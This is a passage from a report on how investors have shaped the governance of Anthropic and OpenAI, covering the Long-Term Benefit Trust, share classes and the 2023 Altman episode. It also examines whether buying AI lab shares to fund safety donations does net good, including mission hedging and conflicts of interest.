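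The FTX money was probably harder to replace. Anthropic had no product on sale when it raised $580 million, in the same month that Adept raised $65 million. Venture investment was already falling from its 2021 peak, and ChatGPT's release was still seven months away. It is hard to think of another investor, apart from a large technology company, that would have put $500 million into a 40-person research lab then. A technology company would probably have wanted something in return, such as a commitment to use its cloud service.

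That gap in the market did not last long. By March 2023, Google had invested $400 million, and Spark Capital was leading a $300 million investment that valued Anthropic at $4.1 billion before the new money, according to The Information's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation*. So without FTX, Anthropic might have spent most of a year with around $200 million instead of $700 million, then raised more in the boom that followed ChatGPT. In the meantime, it would have had less computing power and perhaps a weaker model to show investors.

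If others would have supplied 80% of the Series A, its investors added about $25 million. If others would have supplied only 30% of FTX's $500 million in time to be equally useful, FTX added $350 million. These percentages are guesses, but they would have to change a lot before the Series A added more than FTX did. Bankman-Fried therefore probably made the most financial difference of any investor, although he had no vote and FTX went bankrupt within seven months of the investment.

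Venture firms would also have made different demands. If the founders picked investors like Tallinn to keep the profit motive at a distance, his money gave them a freedom that venture capital might not have. This makes his defence awkward, because it is hard to claim both that his money was fully replaceable and that it protected the company's strategy. The Vox reporter who visited Anthropic in July 2023 was shown a plan to give a trust, whose members would own no shares, the power to elect most of the board. A lab that needed venture money from the first day might have found that harder to arrange. Whether this counts in favour of Tallinn's decision depends on how much good the unusual structure does.

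### Half a percent of the money

By June 30, 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion, according to the filing Mowshowitz quotes. The Series A was 0.09% of that, and the first two rounds together were 0.5%. Those figures overstate the share that came from people worried about safety, since investors like Schmidt had other reasons for investing. The foundations' $7.5 million isn't part of that share, because the money went to FTX's creditors.

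However, the early rounds' share of Anthropic's total funding is a poor measure of their effect, because most of the total arrived after the company had succeeded. The first two rounds made up all of its announced funding until early 2023 and nearly half of the $1.45 billion it had raised by July of that year. Most of the later money was also still unspent at the end of June 2026, when Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had therefore spent only about $9.4 billion more than its customers had paid it, and the first two rounds equal about 7.5% of that $9.4 billion.

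Later investors were paying for what the early money had built. When venture firms began to compete for AI companies in 2023, Anthropic already had a research team, two years of experiments and a language model. A rival founded that spring would have had to start from nothing, however much money it raised. If the early backers brought Anthropic to that point even six months sooner, they may have changed its place in the race far more than a reader would guess from the 0.5% figure. That would be good if Anthropic makes other labs more careful, but harmful if it mainly makes them hurry.

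Early investors also get a much larger share of the company for their money. In 2021, $124 million bought about a fifth of Anthropic, but at its $965 billion valuation in May 2026 it would have bought about 0.01%. The Series A shareholders had a seat on the board, which Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, held in July 2023, according to Vox. Tallinn told Äripäev in 2025 that several later funding rounds had heavily diluted the stake held by his investment company, Metaplanet.

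## How far investors have steered OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic soon needed far more money than backers like Tallinn could supply, so they raised it from technology companies, venture firms and state funds. Each lab set up a legal structure meant to stop investors from overriding its mission, and several disputes since 2023 have tested those structures. Investor pressure changed a decision in some of these disputes, while in others reporters learned only that investors had complained or made calls.

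### Altman's removal and return

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 its directors moved the research into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. The directors kept control of the subsidiary and capped its investors' profits. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI told every investor that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026).

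Microsoft later committed up to $13 billion for 49% of the subsidiary, but it had no seat on the board. On November 17, 2023, the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Some directors reportedly also thought he was selling products too fast to be safe. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the announcement.

Microsoft privately pressed for Altman's return, and the venture firm Thrive Capital campaigned for it alongside other investors, but none of them could vote out a director. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die, one replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. After two days of lobbying, the board appointed a different interim chief executive.

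Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to lead a new research team. On November 20, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Two days later, the board agreed to bring Altman back. All but one of the directors who had removed him left, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

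The pressure did change a decision, but the investors didn't manage it alone. Appeals to the board had failed, and the directors reversed themselves only when they faced losing nearly the whole staff. Microsoft made that threat believable by offering the staff jobs, which few other investors could have done. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* adds that the employees held valuable equity in the company. They stood to lose money if it collapsed, so they were partly investors themselves.

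Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, call directors like OpenAI's "guardians" because they choose their own successors and can put a mission ahead of investors' financial interests. The only earlier example they know of is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli seller. Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value in the fight that followed, then gave the Israeli seller a permanent right to sell the ice cream.

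Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. Altman stayed, most of the directors who distrusted him lost their seats, and Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati later left to found rival labs. If they are right, the investors' victory may have left OpenAI less careful than before the board acted. But they accept that the directors may have acted for reasons other than safety, perhaps because they disliked Altman. In that case, the episode is much weaker evidence that investors overturned a safety decision.

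### What new money bought

Investors also used the terms of their funding to press OpenAI to restructure. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, press reports said investors could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. In spring 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank led a round worth up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. According to a Reuters report that Fried and Reiter cite, SoftBank wanted OpenAI to become an ordinary for-profit corporation with no cap on profits.

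OpenAI had announced a plan in December 2024 to remove the cap and end the nonprofit's control, leaving it as a large shareholder. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee the nonprofit, had to approve any such change. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. On October 28, two months before SoftBank's deadline, OpenAI completed a restructuring that removed the cap and kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control.

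These financing terms are better evidence of influence than reports of angry phone calls, because they tied a specific sum to a specific change. But OpenAI's managers also wanted a more conventional structure, which they thought would make it easier to raise money. SoftBank's condition may have sped up something they would have done anyway. Two state officials, by contrast, stopped a change that the company had already announced.

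Removing the cap mostly affects who receives the profits. It may also have given investors a stronger reason to favour speed, since they can now keep everything their shares earn if OpenAI wins. In Gan's model of the race, the bigger the prize, the more danger a delay must remove before a lab will accept it.

### Who controls OpenAI now

The Foundation owned 26% of the new company after the restructuring, Microsoft 27%, and other investors and staff 47%. The Foundation alone appoints the directors. Holders of two-thirds of the other voting shares can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, but the Foundation chooses the replacements.

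OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, and its charter goes further than the law requires by making directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. A committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, and the committee's chair can't sit on the company's board. The two attorneys general insisted on these terms.

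On paper, then, investors cannot stop OpenAI from holding back a dangerous model, but it is less clear whether the Foundation would do so. Nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board, and Fried thinks Altman effectively selected them. Fried tells Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that they are no more constrained than the directors of 2023 were, but that they will probably not do anything drastic soon. Fried and Reiter also point to practical deterrents. Researchers could take an abandoned project to another company, and OpenAI's rivals have caught up, so stopping OpenAI alone would protect the public less than it once might have.

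Investors may get another chance to loosen these rules when OpenAI tries to list its shares. Fried would not be surprised if the company went back to the attorneys general to renegotiate after a disappointing valuation. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had accused Altman and Brockman of breaking a founding agreement, challenged the company in court, but a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026.

### How Anthropic's founders planned to limit investors

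Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, had more freedom in structuring their company because they had no nonprofit to convert. They sold nonvoting shares to some large investors, including Bankman-Fried, Google and Amazon. They also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five people with no financial stake in the company. When the Series C round closed in 2023, Anthropic issued Class T stock, which lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors and eventually a majority. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors who could balance shareholders' interests against the public's when the consequences extend far beyond the company. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic.

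In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the lawyers who designed the Trust describe a "failsafe" that would let a large enough majority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this a kill switch and think it is the main reason Anthropic has avoided a crisis like OpenAI's. Trustees who know that investors can dismiss them have a reason to avoid anything investors would find intolerable.

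While OpenAI was in turmoil in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it couldn't, Time reports. A spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even once it had elected a majority of the board. At the time, it had elected one of the five directors. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought a similar crisis was possible.

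There is no sign that Anthropic changed its rules in response to these calls from investors. But critics argue that Anthropic weakened the Trust by telling nervous shareholders how little the Trust could do, because such a body gets part of its power from people believing it will act.

Investors without votes can also have a subtler kind of influence. In a 2025 message to staff that leaked to the press, Dario Amodei wrote that Gulf investors could gain "some soft power" through the implicit promise of investing again in later rounds. He proposed taking as much money as possible without agreeing to conditions, and refusing if investors asked for them later. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor, joined Anthropic's $30 billion round the following February. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company is following such a policy, because if it does what investors want before they ask, there is no dispute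 to notice.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's investors faced their most public test when the company refused to let the American military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Its military contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of its annual revenue. The government then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which, depending on how officials interpreted the label, might have forced every company doing business with the Pentagon to stop using Claude. That would have cost Anthropic far more than the contract.

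Mathews (2026) spoke to six of Anthropic's roughly 270 investors for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap said he disagreed with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it, but said that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. Alberto Emprin, who runs an Italian seed firm, publicly backed Amodei. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the company and said that Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't.

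Six investors out of 270 are too few to show more than a difference of opinion. The largest shareholders mattered more and were more discreet. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, met the war secretary, Pete Hegseth, and reportedly declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up. He also met Amodei. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted other investors to look for a solution. None of these reports shows an investor threatening to withhold money or Anthropic giving something up in return.

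The dispute was still unresolved on June 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). On August 27 a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, and the case closed, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Investors are not known to have changed the outcome.

Anthropic's investors may have had little bargaining power. The company's valuation more than doubled between February and May, during the dispute, so anyone who refused to buy more shares would have been easy to replace. Standing firm also seems to have attracted customers. Claude became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's app stores, and Anthropic reported record sign-ups. Even Russell doubted that losing the contract would do much harm. The episode shows that Anthropic would accept a serious risk to its business over a principle, but not what it would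 do if a principle clearly cost it a large part of its revenue and investors weren't competing for its shares.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Before its listing in November 2026, Anthropic changed who holds the votes. The prospectus describes five classes of common stock. This report's description of the Class E and Class N shares relies partly on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits? |
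|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and most other shareholders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, as a single share | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, as a single share | Electing and removing most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |
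| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon, and Anthropic's public benefit fund | Almost nothing | Yes |

A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so four people can direct 50.1% of the votes. Financial Express reports that each founder also holds about 3.2% of the Class A stock after the listing, which carries another 1.6% of the votes. Together, the seven have about 22% of the Class A stock and 61% of the votes. The Class F share expires about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

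Class E votes at Anthropic depend almost entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity, with larger pledges carrying more votes. This seems designed to prevent part of what happened at OpenAI, where the employees whose threat brought Altman back also had money at stake. Google or Amazon can't vote with its Class N shares but could sell them at full value, because the shares become ordinary voting shares when sold to an unrelated buyer.

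Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Trust elects three directors, and the other shareholders, led by the founders, elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The committee must also agree before the Trust can remove that director. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such a committee. But the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. The exemption, which was written for companies with a dominant owner, has helped the founders limit the Trust's power.

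### Who could delay a model for safety?

Suppose Anthropic's safety staff want to test a newly trained model for another six months before release. Who could force the company to wait, or to release the model, depends on who disagrees.

*The managers want to wait and investors don't.* Investors can't outvote the founders, so they can't replace the directors whom shareholders elect, and they have no say over the others. They could sue over a six-month delay, though they would probably lose. In a listed public benefit corporation, shareholders with as little as $2 million of stock can ask a court to enforce the duty to balance profit against the public purpose. But Delaware law protects directors who were informed and had no personal conflict, unless no reasonable person could have approved the decision. Anthropic has also warned buyers in its prospectus that its choices may conflict with their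 financial interests.

Suppose the managers want to release a model and the Trust wants to wait. The Trust can't order a delay or dismiss the chief executive, but it can fill its own three seats with directors who favour waiting. If the three directors elected by shareholders side with the managers, the outcome might depend on the judgement of the seventh director, whom neither the Trust nor the founders' committee can remove alone. Four directors could block the release or replace the chief executive. But in Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees vote with them.

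Worried shareholders who wanted to force a delay would lose any general vote unless at least four founders agreed with them, so on their own they could embarrass the managers but not instruct them.

*The managers want to wait and the Trust's directors want to release.* This seems unlikely because the Trust exists to protect the mission, but the trustees choose their successors and could change over time. The Trust's directors could dismiss the chief executive with the seventh director's support, and the founders' 50.1% of the general vote would not directly prevent that. Again, the founders would have to turn to the employees.

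In all four cases investors have almost no formal power, and the founders, the Trust, the seventh director and perhaps the staff actually decide. OpenAI's Foundation has a stronger tool than Anthropic's Trust because its committee can halt a release without first changing the board.

Investors can still refuse to supply more money. Anthropic has committed to roughly $500 billion of computing, some of it over ten years, by the Los Angeles Times' count. Spread evenly over a decade, that is more than $4 billion a month. Its revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If a six-month delay cost it a quarter of its revenue at that rate, it would lose about $8.4 billion, or roughly 6% of the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of June. It could cover that without raising money. But The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked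 about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is expected to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in its first two years as a listed company. The more of this it has to borrow or raise by selling shares, the more it will care what investors think of a delay.

Competition may matter more than either. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause work on dangerous models, saying it would no longer pause if a rival had released a comparable or better one. Fried and Reiter attribute the change to competitive pressure. Investors did not vote on the change, which was announced in the same month as the $30 billion round, so they may have welcomed it without asking for it.

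### Does the Trust have real power?

The Trust's defenders point first to its power over the board, where it can choose three directors and has a say over a fourth. They add that Anthropic consults the trustees on changes to its safety policy and sends them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. They see the Trust as a backstop in case different managers or larger sums of money push the company away from its mission, so they don't think its quietness so far proves it is weak.

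An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and that outsiders could not tell how easily because Anthropic had not published the terms. The prospectus has answered some of this but has also given critics a new argument. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trustees can't make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the directors if they disagree with them. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety one. The current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and another trustee, Ben Bernanke, ran the Federal Reserve.

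Fried doubts both that the Trust is powerless and that more power would be better. He told the New York Times, in an article the Irish Times reprinted, that the new arrangement had "watered down" the Trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed. He thinks the trustees can push in a certain direction but can't go too far. He worries about giving them too much power because guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI acted boldly and got the opposite of what they wanted. Those are only two cases, though, and in both the guardians lost partly because someone else could undo their decision. A Trust that had the staff's loyalty and controlled the computing as well as the board might have won.

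The trustees are not known to have publicly opposed Anthropic's managers, so both views fit the record so far. The two views would predict different outcomes if the trustees wanted an expensive delay to a release and the founders did not. A sensible middle position is that the Trust can make such a release slower and more embarrassing, because the founders would have to overrule it openly, but probably can't stop founders who are united and have the staff's support.

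### Investors who already agree

If investors and a company rarely clash in public, it might mean that the investors have little influence, or that both wanted the same things from the start. Anthropic picked some of its early backers because they shared its worries, and many of them had ties to effective altruism. Investors who thought its safety commitments were foolish could buy shares in another lab. One of the six people Mathews interviewed had recently sold all their shares, which removes a possible dissenter without leaving a record of any dispute.

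The public listing drew in investors who had less reason to agree, but they don't seem to have asked much about governance. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told the New York Times that investment managers called him often before the offering, but that few of the calls concerned the company's governance. He thought its willingness to put safety ahead of money might put some of them off. Paul Abrahimzadeh of the investment firm 1789 Capital said that investors had to own the shares and were asking only about the price. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds and has long criticised founders who keep control with a small stake, said it would wait and see.

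Better tests come from events investors could not have planned for when they bought their shares. OpenAI's backers had accepted in writing that the mission came before their returns, but they fought the board when it acted on that principle in 2023. Anthropic's backers disagreed about the Pentagon, but those who disliked the company's stand mostly did no more than say so. The difference may reflect the investors' values, and it may also reflect what they stood to lose. OpenAI's investors could have lost everything within days, while Anthropic's shares were more than doubling in value.

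## Using gains from AI shares to pay for safety work

An investor who can't change what a lab does can still give away the profits from owning part of it. Jaan Tallinn describes his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that well-known founders will raise money with or without him, and that he can give more when he is richer. He also thinks his donations matter most if AI advances quickly, which is when he expects to have the most to give.

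### What donors have paid so far

Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks a panel of evaluators to judge applications from nonprofits. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists rounds that add up to $18 million in 2022, $42 million in 2023 and $24 million in 2024. A critic who counted the fund's grants found $16 million for 2022 and $41 million for 2024. The critic's 2024 figure may include grants made outside the rounds, since the fund started a committee that year to make grants on its own initiative. Tallinn says about half of his giving doesn't appear on the fund's list, and he puts his 2024 total at $51 million.

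The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.3 million in 2025, of which about $29 million was for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that $9.7 million of the total was promised only as a match for other people's donations, so a charity that finds no other donors gets none of that money. For 2026, the fund planned to give $10 million to $20 million in its main track, according to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

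The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants that its evaluators recommended beyond those Tallinn was paying for, in the hope that other donors would fund them. Tallinn has said his giving is limited partly by cryptocurrency prices and partly by owning assets that he can't easily sell. For five years he pledged to give away at least the value of 20,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, which came to $42 million in 2024. So his donations up to then probably depended more on cryptocurrency than on Anthropic.

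Dustin Moskovitz has given far more, but mostly from the fortune he made at Facebook rather than from AI shares. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), his and his wife Cari Tuna's grantmaking organisation, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and other causes, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally.

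### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's people have promised sums hundreds of times larger than Tallinn's grants. The table uses the share price used in each published estimate, $83 for the founders and about $95 for the rest.

| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | $112 billion, or 80% of their shares | Pledged |
| Other staff | About $23 billion | Pledged |
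| Anthropic's match of staff donations | About $53 billion | Shares reserved |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion, or 5% of the company | Shares transferred, $200 million committed to a use |

The last three rows come from a TechCrunch estimate summarised in UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Anthropic matches share donations three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable.

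Nobody has promised that this money will go to AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment pays for research on how AI affects workers, and Anthropic lists the fund's priorities as workplaces, career changes, income support, workers' stakes in AI growth and public investment. Staff choose their own causes, and TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of their money will go to AI safety research and groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that also gives heavily to global health and animal welfare.

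If the founders kept their pledge and gave 1% of it to safety, the field would receive $1.1 billion, more than seven times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds have awarded since 2019. But the money could take years to reach anyone doing the work, because donors can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that counts as a charity for tax purposes, and decide later where the money should go.

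### What the listing changed

Before November 2026, Anthropic's shareholders could sell only when somebody arranged a sale. In 2025 the company bought shares from people who had worked there for at least two years, up to 20% of each person's holding and no more than $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In an April 2026 sale, buyers couldn't get as many shares as they wanted because staff preferred to keep them. OpenAI staff had fewer options for giving and waited 18 months, until November 2025, for a chance to donate shares, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025).

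The listing lets Anthropic's shareholders sell on a public market, but most have signed agreements to wait. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists the lock-up dates from the preliminary prospectus, and Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* gives the rules for staff.

| Holder | When they can sell |
|---|---|
| Staff | 10% on the first day, another 35% after the first quarterly results, then only by plans fixed in advance |
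| Investors with less than 0.5% of the company | In stages from December 15, 2026 |
| Some investors with more than 0.5% | In stages over up to a year |
| Co-founders | Up to 29% by mid-May 2027, the rest by mid-November 2027 |

Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* gives the December date. At the offer price, 0.5% of Anthropic was worth about $7.5 billion, so an early backer with a smaller stake can soon start using it to fund grants. Many staff can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring. Existing shareholders sold 23.65 million shares in the offering for about $2 billion, but they did not have to donate the proceeds.

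### Mission hedging

Tallinn's remark that his donations matter most when AI moves fast is an argument for mission hedging, which means holding shares that rise when the problem a donor works on gets worse. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran developed the idea for charitable foundations. In the standard example, a foundation that fights climate change buys oil shares. Its wealth then rises if the world burns more oil than expected and falls if the world burns less, so it has more money when the problem is bigger.

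Suppose a donor has $100 million, and fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. An ordinary portfolio grows to $110 million either way. AI shares grow to $180 million if progress is fast and fall to $40 million if it is slow, so they also average $110 million. Because fast progress makes safety work more urgent, a donated dollar does three units of good if progress is fast and one unit if it is slow.

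| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary portfolio | $110 million | $110 million | $110 million |
| AI shares | $180 million | $40 million | $110 million |
| Good done with the ordinary portfolio | 330 | 110 | 220 |
| Good done with AI shares | 540 | 40 | 290 |

The AI shares do about a third more good than the ordinary portfolio with the same average amount of money. This assumes that AI shares rise when progress is fast and that a dollar does more good then. If a dollar did only half a unit of good under fast progress, because there was too little time to use it, the ordinary portfolio would do more good, 82.5 units against 65.

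### Testing the hedge

Michael Dickens, who writes about how charitable donors should invest, tested mission hedging for AI in 2022. He asked whether a donor who sold a little of an existing holding would do more good by putting the money in AI shares or in the portfolio with the best return for its risk. The donor could borrow to buy more of that portfolio, raising both risk and return.

Dickens used three proxies to estimate how much AI progress varies from year to year. Annual revenue growth across American industries from 1973 to 2013 had a standard deviation of 18% to 20%, scores on standard AI tests about 15%, and forecasts of when general AI will arrive 4% to 9%. The true standard deviation of AI progress could therefore be anywhere from about 4% to 20%.

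Dickens then looked for shares that track AI progress and found only weak correlations. The average correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns was 0.21, and it fell to 0.04 after he subtracted the market's overall movement. Shares in chip companies had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI tests, barely higher than the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Dickens concluded that a simple portfolio of AI shares would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress.

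With these inputs, hedging usually did less good than the ordinary portfolio. A simplified version of the sum shows why. Dickens assumed that a global portfolio returns 5% a year with a volatility of 9%. Borrowing at 2% until its volatility reaches 30% raises the return to about 12%. He assumed that AI shares return 7% with a volatility of 25%, and the same treatment brings them to about 8%. The hedge therefore costs about 4 percentage points of return a year. If a dollar's usefulness rises in step with AI progress, the hedge is worth roughly:

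correlation × volatility of the shares × volatility of AI progress

With the most favourable inputs, that is 0.3 × 30% × 20%, or 1.8 points a year. If the volatility of progress is 4% rather than 20%, it is about 0.4 points a year.

In this version, hedging would come out ahead only if the correlation were about 0.67 instead of 0.3, or if AI shares returned about 9% a year instead of 7%. Dickens likewise found that hedging looked better when the AI shares were especially volatile and closely tied to progress, and when he was pessimistic about the ordinary portfolio. With his more optimistic figures for the ordinary portfolio, the gap in returns is about 10 points, too large for even a perfect correlation to close.

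Dickens also tried a model in which donations pay for safety research until advanced AI arrives, while wealth keeps growing. He found no reasonable inputs that favoured hedging. But he says he more or less made up his assumptions about how a dollar's usefulness changes with AI progress, and different assumptions could change the answer.

The correlation may also be out of date. In 2022 the leading AI researchers worked mostly at companies like Google, whose share prices depended on other businesses. A donor can now buy shares in Anthropic, which does little besides AI. But one lab is still an imperfect hedge, because Anthropic could lose to a rival while AI as a whole advanced quickly.

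The test doesn't cover a donor who thinks the market underrates AI. Such a donor expects higher returns from AI shares and would buy them even without wanting a hedge. Most of the money now available to Anthropic's early backers exists because they bought early and the company succeeded, which doesn't show that AI shares are a good hedge.

### How much good must a safety dollar do?

Buying new shares in a lab may speed up the danger that the donations are supposed to reduce. The plan breaks even when the extra safety money undoes the harm from the extra money the lab receives. For each dollar invested, with growth measured as the multiple of the original investment:

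harm each safety dollar must undo = (1 − replacement share) ÷ (share donated × (growth of the AI shares − growth of the alternative))

The alternative matters because a donor who avoided AI shares would also have had money to give. The table applies the formula to $100 of new shares, using invented figures.

| Case | Extra money for the lab | Extra money for safety | Lab spending each safety dollar must offset |
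|---|---|---|---|
| Early round, 30% replaced, shares grow tenfold, alternative doubles, all donated | $70 | $800 | $0.09 |
| Late round, 95% replaced, shares grow 1.5 times, alternative 1.2 times, all donated | $5 | $30 | $0.17 |
| Same late round, a tenth donated | $5 | $3 | $1.67 |

In the first two cases, the plan would do more good than harm even if each dollar of safety spending did much less good than a dollar of lab spending did harm. But the first case assumes that the lab succeeds. An investor who backs several young labs must average the winners with the failures, and if their average growth is no better than the alternative's, the plan cannot work no matter how effective the safety spending is.

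Investors' gains on AI shares may never be donated, as happened with FTX. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give away much of his wealth. Anthropic kept the money he invested, but after FTX collapsed, the gain on the shares went to FTX's creditors instead of safety groups.

An employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has argued for investing in AI shares using an estimate of his employer's impact. He supposes that a pause would cut spending on AI infrastructure by $1 trillion, that METR has a 2.5% chance of contributing substantially to one, and that it would then be responsible for 10% of the cut. METR's work would therefore reduce this spending by an expected $2.5 billion, and he assumes another $50 million in funding would reduce it by the same amount again. If someone invested $5 billion in Nvidia and half of it reached AI infrastructure,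 donating an extra return of 1%, or $50 million, to METR would be enough to cancel the harm.

The result depends heavily on inputs that are guesses. If METR's chance of contributing were a hundred times smaller, the shares would have to earn an extra 100%. Another participant in the discussion replied that AI companies can also spend money on lobbying, and that a dollar spent against a pause may be as effective as a dollar spent for one. Gan's race model suggests a smaller correction, since labs would cancel part of the benefit by speeding up.

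The calculation looks different for people who already own shares. Tallinn's money reached Anthropic years ago, and if he sells now, another investor will own his shares. Selling mainly changes how much risk he bears and when he can give. Most of the founders' shares were never an outside investment, so the harm or good the founders did came from starting the company.

### Conflicts of interest

Critics of the policy think owning shares changes what people are willing to say. Someone who intends to give away a fortune in Anthropic stock has a motive to believe that a pause is impossible, that AI will arrive slowly enough for the shares to keep rising, and that selling can wait. Putting the shares in a charitable account removes the personal profit, but the critics reply that people also want to be able to give away a billion dollars. Moskovitz's transfer to a nonprofit addresses the concern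 about personal profit but not the one about wanting a fortune to give away.

Tallinn's grants are some evidence against the strongest version of this worry. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, although $1.4 million of that depended on matching donations. It also recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, a project that scrutinises the labs' safety practices. One critic still found Tallinn's published priorities too soft on AI companies, and Tallinn agreed that they needed updating. He also took on the conflict of interest knowingly, and shareholders who haven't considered it may behave differently.

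The groups that receive the money could also have a conflict of interest. A nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models might depend on donors whose shares would lose value if it published something alarming. Such donors could be difficult for a small field to avoid, because staff pledges and the company's match are together worth perhaps $76 billion.

People can limit the bias by deciding in advance what would change their minds. Before joining in 2021, one Anthropic employee wrote down conditions for quitting, and later added others, such as the company abolishing the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. Similarly, an investor could publish concerns about a lab before buying its shares, as one of Tallinn's critics suggested.

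### Money that vanishes or comes too late

*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that AI shares may be the opposite of a hedge. Donations are probably most urgent if advanced AI goes badly, but a serious accident could also sharply lower AI companies' share prices. If AI shares in the earlier example fell to $40 million when progress was fast and dangerous and rose to $180 million when it was slow and safe, the average good done would be 150 instead of 290, below the 220 from the ordinary portfolio.

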